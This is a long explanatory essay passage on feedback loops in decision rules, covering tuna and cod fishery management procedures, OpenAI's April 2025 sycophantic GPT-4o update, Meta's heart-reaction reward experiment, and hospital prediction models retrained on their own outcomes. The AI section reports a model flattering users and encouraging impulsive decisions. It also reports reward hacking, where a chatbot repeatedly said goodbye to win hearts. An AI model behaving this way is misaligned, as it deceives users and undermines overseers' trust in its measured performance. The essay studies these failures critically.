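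### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna provide better evidence of how an adopted procedure performs. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets the total catch of this large, valuable fish, which lives across the southern oceans. In *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*, Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010) write that the commission's members struggled for almost a decade to agree on a catch limit because the assessments were so uncertain. In 2002 the members began work on a rule, to be agreed in advance, for setting the limit.

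The commission adopted the Bali Procedure in 2011. According to the CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*, the stock then grew from about 5 per cent of its original spawning biomass in 2010 to about 20 per cent in 2020. The commission had to replace the procedure because the aerial survey of young tuna it relied on had ended. It adopted the Cape Town Procedure in 2019 and has used it to set catches since 2021.

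The new procedure uses three kinds of data (CCSBT, 2025). The first is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats. The second is gene tagging, in which scientists take tissue from two-year-old tuna, release them, and later look for the same DNA in the catch. If they sample 5,000 live fish and later find 20 of them among 10,000 caught fish, there were probably about 2.5 million fish of that age. The third comes from comparing the DNA of young and adult tuna to find close relatives. The fewer parent-offspring pairs scientists find, the larger the adult stock must be. Neither genetic method depends on how efficient the fleet is. That dependence was one of the problems with the catch rates for northern cod.

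Scientists adjusted the rule until the simulated stocks had a 50 per cent chance of reaching 30 per cent of their original size by 2035. The catch limit stays the same for three years and can then rise or fall by at most 3,000 tonnes. The operating models also included plausible levels of illegal catch, so the rule did not depend on every boat reporting honestly.

According to the CCSBT, the latest assessment, from 2026, puts the stock's reproductive output at 28 per cent of its original level, up from 23 per cent in the 2023 one. Fishing mortality is about 55 per cent of the rate that would give the largest sustainable catch. The commission now expects to reach its 30 per cent target by 2028, seven years early.

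This is an impressive recovery, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the procedure. No second stock of the same fish stayed under the old system for comparison, and young tuna have been more plentiful than in the very poor years of the early 2000s. The evidence is clearer that the procedure made negotiations easier. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reports that countries now argue about their shares rather than the total, and quotes Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts, who calls the procedure the "gold standard" for tuna.

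### When the rule can change

Under a management procedure, the catch limit still responds to new data. In 2025 scientists ran the Cape Town calculation with the latest catch rates and genetic estimates, and it gave a limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029, up from 20,647. This is passive learning, since nobody varies the catch to find out more. But the choice of data, the equations and the cap on how much the catch limit can change stay fixed between reviews, which take place every six years. The next review is in 2027.

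*Some lessons from implementing management procedures* says that managers need reviews and a way to intervene, despite the appeal of leaving such a rule to run like "clockwork". The tuna commission can intervene in what it calls exceptional circumstances. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2025), in *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances*, define these as events or observations outside the range on which scientists tested the procedure, where following its catch limit could be very risky or inappropriate. Each year scientists check for them, judge how serious they are, and decide whether to change their advice.

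In 2025 the main worry was the Japanese catch rate. The 2024 figure was the highest since the series began in 1969 and was at the edge of the range the operating models had predicted. The fleet now fishes in fewer places, so a statistical model has to estimate catch rates in the places it no longer visits, and some of those estimates were high for 2022 to 2024. The boats may also have started to keep or target more small fish. Preece and colleagues thought the danger to the stock was low but the effect on the catch limit was large, because this index was the main reason for the limit's increase.

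A year later the commission's scientists decided that the catch rate for 2025 did count as an exceptional circumstance. They kept their advice because catch rates were rising and they considered the risk low, and the commission adopted the full increase of 3,000 tonnes. Their argument is partly circular, since the rising trend comes from the index in doubt. The decision has other support, including the low fishing mortality and the gene-tagging estimates of young fish, and the cap limited the increase to 15 per cent. Still, the check left the final decision to people's judgement.

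A procedure also depends on a continued supply of data. The commission cut funding for gene tagging in 2024 and then changed the programme. Preece and colleagues called this an exceptional circumstance too, because nobody had tested the rule with the new kind of data. If the changes last, they want scientists to develop and test a new procedure.

A small cod stock south of Newfoundland, separate from northern cod, has departed more seriously from the simulated conditions. Canada adopted a procedure for this stock as part of a rebuilding plan and has used it since the 2023/24 season. Scientists then corrected the fish weights they were using, which lowered the estimated stock to 40 per cent of its limit. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026), the simulations did not test fishing below this level, so nobody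 knows how the rule performs at such low levels. The rule allowed up to 1,465 tonnes in 2026, more than the previous year's catch limit of 1,250. The department warned that it was probably overestimating the stock, advised the lowest possible catches, and called for a review of the procedure.

A rule that is safe for a large stock can be dangerous for a small one. Suppose the 15 per cent rule is applied again, this time to a stock of *N* tonnes that grows by 0.28*N*(1 − *N*/2000), which is 140 tonnes when *N* is 1,000. Suppose also that the survey is accurate at 1,000 tonnes but its reading is proportional to the square root of the stock, as catch rates can be. A stock that starts at 1,000 tonnes settles safely at about 810. One that starts at 400 gives a survey reading of 632, so the rule allows a catch of 95 tonnes while the stock grows by only 90, and the stock keeps shrinking. Scientists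 who tested the rule only from 1,000 tonnes, with small random errors, would probably have approved it.

### Fixed rules and yearly assessments

Many fisheries instead rely on the best assessment available each year. Scientists can then fix a fault as soon as they find it, as they tried to do for northern cod in 2026 by leaving out the recent tagging data. But nobody has tested the resulting sequence of models and decisions as a whole, and each new choice gives people who want a particular quota a chance to press for it. A fixed procedure gives them fewer chances, but an error in the rule may last until the next review.

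The two are hard to compare in simulation because it is hard to simulate a committee that might change its model every year. The closest evidence comes from assessments that managers refit regularly without changing their structure. Huynh, Legault and colleagues (2022), in *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach*, tested such assessments on two New England stocks, Gulf of Maine cod and pollock, both of which had a downward retrospective pattern.

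Huynh and colleagues built three operating models for the cod, each of which could explain the pattern. In the first, the fleet had since 2009 caught 2.25 times as much as it reported. In the second, natural mortality had more than doubled. The third combined smaller versions of both problems. The simulated managers refitted their assessment every three years for 50 years, in 100 runs of each model.

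Some of these managers also measured how much too high earlier estimates had turned out and reduced the newest one accordingly. If past estimates were typically 50 per cent too high, for example, they would cut an estimate of 900 tonnes to 600.

Where natural mortality had risen, the cod stock tended to crash without this correction and survived with it, although overfishing still occurred more often than not. The pollock stock stayed large with or without the correction, which mainly reduced the catch. The same retrospective pattern can therefore be dangerous in one fishery and fairly harmless in another, and managers cannot tell which from the assessment alone.

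One result resembles the forecast trap. In the operating model where unreported catches were the only problem, natural mortality did not rise. Without any correction, the assessment that wrongly assumed a rise still did better than the one with the right natural mortality. Neither assessment allowed for the missing catches, and assuming the false rise happened to offset some of the damage from that omission.

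Huynh and colleagues also checked whether future data could be used to identify the right operating model. Guessing among the three would be right a third of the time. For cod, their method identified the right model in 50 to 80 per cent of cases under three of the five rules, including both with the correction, and in fewer than half under the other two. For pollock, it often did little better than guessing. A rule can therefore affect how much managers learn, even if they chose it only to protect the stock.

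### Can a simulation find lock-in?

MSE can reveal lock-in only if at least one operating model contains the mechanism that causes it. The invented fishery with two wrong growth curves shows how important that condition is. Suppose scientists compare two rules for this fishery. One refits both curves to the data and sets the catch by the likelier one, and the other always holds the stock at 63. The table shows the yearly catch each rule settles at.

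| Operating model | Learn which curve is likelier | Always hold the stock at 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Model 2 | 43.75 | 40.8 |
| The true curve | 43.75 | 47.2 |

If the scientists use only Model 1 and Model 2 as operating models, the learning rule never does worse than the fixed rule and sometimes does better, so they will choose it. They have to add the true curve as a third operating model for the test to show that learning can lower the catch. Even then, the average catches over the three models are almost equal, at 39.7 for the learning rule and 39.8 for the fixed one, and the scientists would still have to decide how much weight to give the case in which learning does worse.

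Boettiger cites MSE as both a form of iterative learning and a source of robust policies. Both descriptions are fair, because agencies can use it either way. An agency is seeking robustness when it looks for a rule with acceptable results on every operating model. If it later drops the operating models that forecast worst and tunes the rule to the rest, it is again choosing models by their forecasts and could fall into the forecast trap.

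An AI developer could in principle test its rule for loosening or tightening safeguards in the same way. Replaying past conversations before a release, as OpenAI has done, tests the new system rather than the rule. Testing the rule would require simulated users who react to the safeguards, for example by rephrasing a dangerous request until the classifier misses it. There appears to be no published management strategy evaluation of an AI developer's rule.

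Such a test would still cover only the errors its designers thought to include. In the 1980s, scientists could have tried their northern cod assessment on simulated stocks in which one survey miscounted every age group. They would probably have found that it led to quotas far too high after a survey like the one in 1986. But Myers and Cadigan did not publish their analysis of such errors until after the fishery had closed.

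## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. The new version praised bad ideas, fuelled people's anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within a week. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correcting. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, had no launch test for flattery, and released the update largely because test users liked it.

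### From release to rollback

The main account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. It explains that the last stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

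For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline tests, which use prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted positively.

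*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Test users preferred the answers of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people, and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If this reporting is accurate, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

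The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that the old system prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". If that is right, the training was probably not the only cause of the flattery.

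### Approval as both reward and evidence

OpenAI used deployment data both to train the update and to decide whether to launch it. Ratings from past users were a training reward, and the reactions of A/B test users were evidence for the launch decision. Because both measured approval, the A/B test could have shown that the training had failed to please people, but not that pleasing them was the wrong aim.

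The overlap may have gone further than the thumbs ratings. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe an older method that trained GPT-4o on which of two answers users preferred. ChatGPT collected millions of these comparisons a day. According to the article, some employees had warned that relying too heavily on such data could make the model unsafe.

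Suppose someone asks a model about a bad business plan. The ratings can be enough to change whether the model answers honestly or flatters them.

| Answer | Main reward | User rating |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.85 |

If ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

- honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.55*w* = 0.8 − 0.25*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.85*w* = 0.6 + 0.25*w*

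The two answers score the same when *w* is 0.4. With 30 per cent of the weight on ratings, the honest answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.675. With 50 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin. Real training is less abrupt, but a modest change in the weights can still change which kind of answer it favours.

An A/B test that measures only ratings will give 0.85 for the flattering version and 0.55 for the honest one, whatever *w* is, so it can't show that *w* is too high. Adding more test users will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Someone who tracked the main reward separately would see it fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

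The example also shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose three changes each move 15 per cent of the weight to signals that favour flattery as strongly as the ratings do. With only one change, honesty still scores higher than flattery, by 0.76 to 0.64. With all three, those signals carry 45 per cent of the weight and flattery scores slightly higher. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but only tests of the combined version could have caught a problem like this.

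### How much people like flattery

The invented ratings are based on the assumption that people strongly prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this by asking 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic group rated the chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher on average and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

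Ratings from real use also support this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated. They looked for conversations that risked distorting a person's beliefs, or in which the person handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But people choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

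*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, provides the strongest evidence against a general preference for flattery. It examined three collections of human judgements about which of several answers was better. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. In the other two, the gaps were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and the model should have agreed.

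The results behind these averages vary widely, however. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two answers. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values, with raters from five countries, it was −2.3 points, meaning the raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Approval may therefore be a reasonable guide for many questions but a bad one for personal advice. OpenAI admitted after the rollback that it had not focused on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

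### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has tested something close to the invented example on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which the signal was the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a program to predict which replies would get hearts, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed and compared three weights for hearts, with at least a million user prompts for each version.

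| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still talking. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

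Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the prediction program's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. But the version with the most hearts had the lowest helpfulness score. As in Boettiger's simulated fishery, an accurate forecast would have led a developer towards a worse decision, in this case because the program predicted hearts rather than helpfulness.

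Han and colleagues noticed the trade-off because they read samples of the replies and also scored helpfulness with a program trained on expert judgements. They thought the version with a weight of 0.1 balanced the two goals well, and advised against using predicted hearts alone to approve a release.

### What monitoring caught and missed

One could also read the April update as a success for learning from deployment. Tests before release missed the fault, but monitoring after release exposed it within three days. OpenAI could then restore an earlier version, an option that fishery managers don't have with an overfished stock. OpenAI argues that real use helps it notice subtle problems that its tests do not cover.

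This is a fair point about conspicuous faults. Users complained publicly almost at once, and one got the chatbot to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Much of the useful evidence came from people's descriptions of what was wrong, which average ratings and return rates don't provide.

Monitoring did much less to correct the milder sycophancy that preceded the April update. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

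OpenAI had received other warnings in March. Altman and other leaders got strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not show that ChatGPT caused them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI adopted the idea only months later. At the time, the company was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

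Whether the A/B data made the launch decision worse depends on what OpenAI would have done without them. OpenAI says it launched the update because users reacted positively. Without the data, it might have delayed the update because of the testers' doubts, in which case the data made the decision worse. But the offline tests also looked good, so OpenAI might have launched anyway.

In the commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, software developer Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over the doubts of its hands-on testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so outsiders can't tell how much weight these doubts deserved.

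### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B results were good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

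The next major model was less sycophantic by OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o an offline sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the offline result has a weakness similar to that of the April launch test. The model may have learned to avoid what the scoring detects while still flattering people in other ways.

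Outside tests make the improvement more credible. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. An MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. OpenAI updated the model again in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent.

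But many users disliked the change because they found GPT-5 cold, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that site had shown the strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. The commercial reasons for pursuing approval remained, though none of this shows that later models became more sycophantic.

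OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by November 2025. The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Families accuse the company of putting engagement before safety, while OpenAI and some others say it is unclear how much AI contributed. The cases cover many months, so they cannot show how much harm the April update did in the few days it was live.

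Personalisation may also make chatbots more sycophantic. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the problem in some cases, and Altman called for more personalisation in his December memo. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed directly before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. A launch test that leaves out users' profiles and past conversations could therefore make a chatbot look less sycophantic than it is in everyday use.

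## Hospital prediction models retrained on the patients they helped

Unlike OpenAI's user ratings, which measured whether people liked an answer, hospital records measure outcomes that clearly matter, such as whether a patient got worse or died. The records can still mislead anyone who uses them to check or retrain a prediction model, because doctors act on the predictions and so change what happens to the patient. If a model's warnings help doctors prevent many deaths, many of those warnings will look like false alarms in the records.

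### A useful alert that looks useless

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A warning system flags 100 patients, including 80 of those who would deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent 60 of the 80 from deteriorating.

| | Would deteriorate if untreated | Deteriorate in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged patients | 80 | 20 |
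| 900 other patients | 20 | 20 |

The system's precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, appears to have fallen from 80 to 20 per cent. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, appears to have fallen from 80 to 50 per cent. A hospital that looks only at these figures might switch the system off.

Retraining could do just as much damage. In the new records, only 20 per cent of patients with the warning signs deteriorated, so a system retrained on those records alone will predict a 20 per cent risk for such patients. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent, they will treat nobody, and 100 patients will deteriorate instead of 40. The value of the new data is therefore minus 60 patients. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the retraining treats the records as if no doctor had intervened.

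After that bad year, 80 per cent of patients with the signs will again have deteriorated, and the next retraining will bring the alerts back. Mixing old and new records would make these swings smaller. An equal mix would put the estimated risk at 50 per cent, which is too low but still high enough for treatment.

An AI developer could make the same mistake, although this is an inference from the hospital example. If a filter blocks most attempts to misuse a system, few attempts will cause harm, and a developer that counts only the harm may conclude that such requests are not very dangerous.

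### Retraining in simulated intensive care

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prediction models would become "victims of their own success". In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues estimated how large the damage might be. They trained models on the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, then changed some of the recorded outcomes as if doctors had acted on a prediction and saved the patient.

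The researchers set the models that predicted deaths to flag 90 per cent of the patients who died. Because that share was fixed, a worse model had lower specificity, meaning that it left a smaller share of the surviving patients unflagged.

| What the simulated hospital does | Measured loss |
|---|---|
| Retrains a model that predicts deaths, once | 9–39% of its specificity |
| Builds a model that predicts deaths after using one that predicts kidney injury | 8–15% of its specificity |
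| Uses both models at the same time | 1–28% of their effective accuracy |

The second loss occurs because preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death that would have followed. The third occurs because acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which can make the other model's prediction outdated.

An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, even when doctors saved only 5 per cent of the patients whom the model correctly flagged. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the invented hospital. That hospital kept its alert threshold at 30 per cent, so patients went untreated. Vaid and colleagues reset the threshold after each retraining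 to keep catching 90 per cent of deaths, so their simulated hospital got more false alarms.

Successful treatment may not explain the whole loss. The simulation also changed 1 per cent of correct all-clears to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them safe. Vaid and colleagues evaluated each model on data that still included outcomes altered earlier, so part of the loss may be only apparent, like the fall in precision above. The loss levelled off after two or three retrainings. The study shows that the problem can arise at low levels of use, but it doesn't measure how often retraining has harmed real patients.

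Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* ran a model over six years of emergency department data. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random admitted patient above a random patient who was not admitted, averaged 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Nobody appears to have acted on the predictions, so they could not have distorted the records. Leaving a model unchanged also has risks. Vaid and colleagues mention a sepsis model that went out of use after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the patient population it assessed.

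### Predictions that make themselves true

When a warning system helps people avoid the outcome it predicts, its predictions look worse than they are. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can also look better because it harms people.

In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, because of its side effects. It uses a model to predict who will live for at least six months and treats only those patients. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people who would benefit most.

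With invented numbers, survival at six months might look like this:

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 survive | 70 of 100 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 survive | 20 of 100 survive |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups now differ more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Conversely, a warning system that saves lives can lose accuracy. Interpreting a change in AUROC therefore requires knowing whom doctors treated before the model arrived. Even then, van Amsterdam and colleagues' rules cover only a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature, where doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

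A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with actual rates, would show that something had changed. The model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20 per cent did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for their simple case, that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes no treatment decisions that affect outcomes, so a hospital that required steady calibration would reject every useful model.

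Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital refuses ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. The model predicts 9 per cent for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the model is retrained on data that include these deaths, its prediction for such patients falls to 0 per cent.

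If ECMO later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital will not find out, because they will die without it and their deaths will seem to confirm the model's predictions. The hospital is locked in, like the fishery manager who never let the stock grow large enough to reveal the mistake. The warning system's error is easier to discover, because patients who go without treatment get worse and their records show that the signs were serious after all.

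### A stable point can be a bad one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that change the data they learn from. Let θ be the model in use, *Z* a patient's features and outcome, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about that patient. The central idea is that the distribution of the data depends on the model, which is written as *D*(θ). Ordinary retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss on data collected while the current model was in use.

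They define two special points:

- A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on *D*(θₛ), the data that θₛ itself produces. Retraining then returns the same model.
- A model θₒ is performatively optimal if its average loss on *D*(θₒ) is the lowest that any model achieves on its own data.

The invented hospital shows how the two differ. Take the 100 flagged patients, and suppose doctors now give more treatment the higher the predicted risk θ. Without treatment, 80 per cent deteriorate. At a predicted risk of 80 per cent, doctors give full treatment and only 20 per cent deteriorate. In between, the actual risk is

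0.8 − 0.75θ.

If the hospital starts with a predicted risk of 0.80 and retrains every year on that year's records alone, the prediction goes to 0.20, then 0.65, 0.31 and 0.57, and eventually settles at the stable point of about 0.46. The prediction is now exactly right, but 46 of the 100 patients deteriorate, compared with 20 under the original model.

The optimal point is hardly better for patients. With squared error as the loss, this point is a predicted risk of 47 per cent. The original model has about twice the loss, because it predicts a risk of 80 per cent and only 20 per cent of patients deteriorate, yet it leads to the best care. "Optimal" here refers only to the loss, so a hospital that wants the fewest patients to deteriorate has to measure how many do instead.

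Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss has a suitable shape and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal points lie close together, as they do here. With a sharp treatment threshold, a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data, which is why the hospital with a 30 per cent cut-off swung back and forth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee of stability to many more learning methods. This helps anyone who wants stable predictions, but it does not guarantee that the resulting policy will be good.

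### Remedies and their costs

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record when staff act on a prediction. A hospital could then leave those patients out when it retrains the model. In the invented example, however, that would remove all 100 flagged patients and leave 900 with only 20 cases, none of whom had the clearest warning signs. The hospital could instead include data on which patients were treated because of a prediction, but in the simulations, models came to rely too heavily on this information and did worse on new patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that a prediction influenced, which keeps some of the information but still leaves the model less to learn from.

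With good treatment records, a hospital can instead estimate what would have happened without treatment. If it knows that treatment prevents three-quarters of deteriorations, it can work back from the recorded rate of 20 per cent to the untreated rate of 80 per cent. If it wrongly believes that treatment prevents only half, it will estimate 40 per cent. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such causal estimates need detailed data, ideally from randomised trials. With ordinary records, the estimates also depend on the assumption that nothing unrecorded affected both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is hard to defend when doctors choose treatment partly by how ill a patient looks.

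The most direct solution, a form of active learning, is to withhold the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, who then get the care they would have had without the system. If the invented hospital withholds alerts for one patient in ten, each 1,000 patients will include about ten whose alerts were withheld and whom the system would have flagged. About eight of them will deteriorate, which gives an estimate of the system's true precision, but ten patients are too few for a reliable one. To estimate precision to within about 8 percentage points, the hospital would need 100 such patients. About 60 of them would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it, or fewer if doctors noticed some of these cases unaided.

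A hospital can withhold a model's predictions from some patients so that their records can be used to retrain it without distortion. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that not doing this may be unethical, since retraining on distorted records makes the predictions worse for everyone. They prove that in a large population whose risks keep changing, holding out a group eventually does less harm overall than either ordinary retraining or no retraining. Using synthetic data, they estimate that the best holdout size for a model that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, would be about 10,300 out of 400,000 pregnancies over five years. They accept that a hospital cannot use this method where every patient must receive a prediction.

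Hospitals may already have suitable data from a randomised trial of the treatment. Ordinary records are often no substitute, as Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*. If a hospital treats every patient above a fixed score, its records include no untreated high-scoring patients to give extra weight. A trial's control group does include such patients, but it may be small. Chen and colleagues therefore also use the treated group's data, after adjusting it. In their tests, this identified the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

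These accuracy checks don't show whether patients are better off. To find out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors get access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) offers a less demanding method, which compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. This method doesn't require deliberately withholding alerts, but it gives little information about patients far from the threshold. It also has to account for model updates, through which earlier patients' outcomes affect how doctors treat later ones.

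### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their original application. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), a manufacturer can then make the updates the FDA has authorised without applying again each time. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), followed a version from December 2024.

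Like a fishery's management procedure, such a plan sets in advance how the manager may respond to new data. Its value depends on how the manufacturer tests each update. Suppose the plan for the invented hospital is to compare the old and retrained systems on the latest records and keep the more accurate one. The old system predicted an 80 per cent risk for the flagged patients, and the retrained one predicts 20 per cent, which matches the records. Under this plan, the manufacturer would approve the update that stops the alerts. A closed-loop simulation in which doctors respond to the predictions could catch this mistake.

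Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticised the FDA's earlier guiding principles, and a paper by the European Medicines Agency, for focusing monitoring mostly on predictive performance. They suggest regulators may sometimes need to require monitoring of treatment decisions and patient outcomes too, though other changes at the hospital could affect both. Balcarcel and colleagues want regulators to require audits and periodic recalibration. But requiring recalibration on ordinary records could repeat the error in their own ECMO example.

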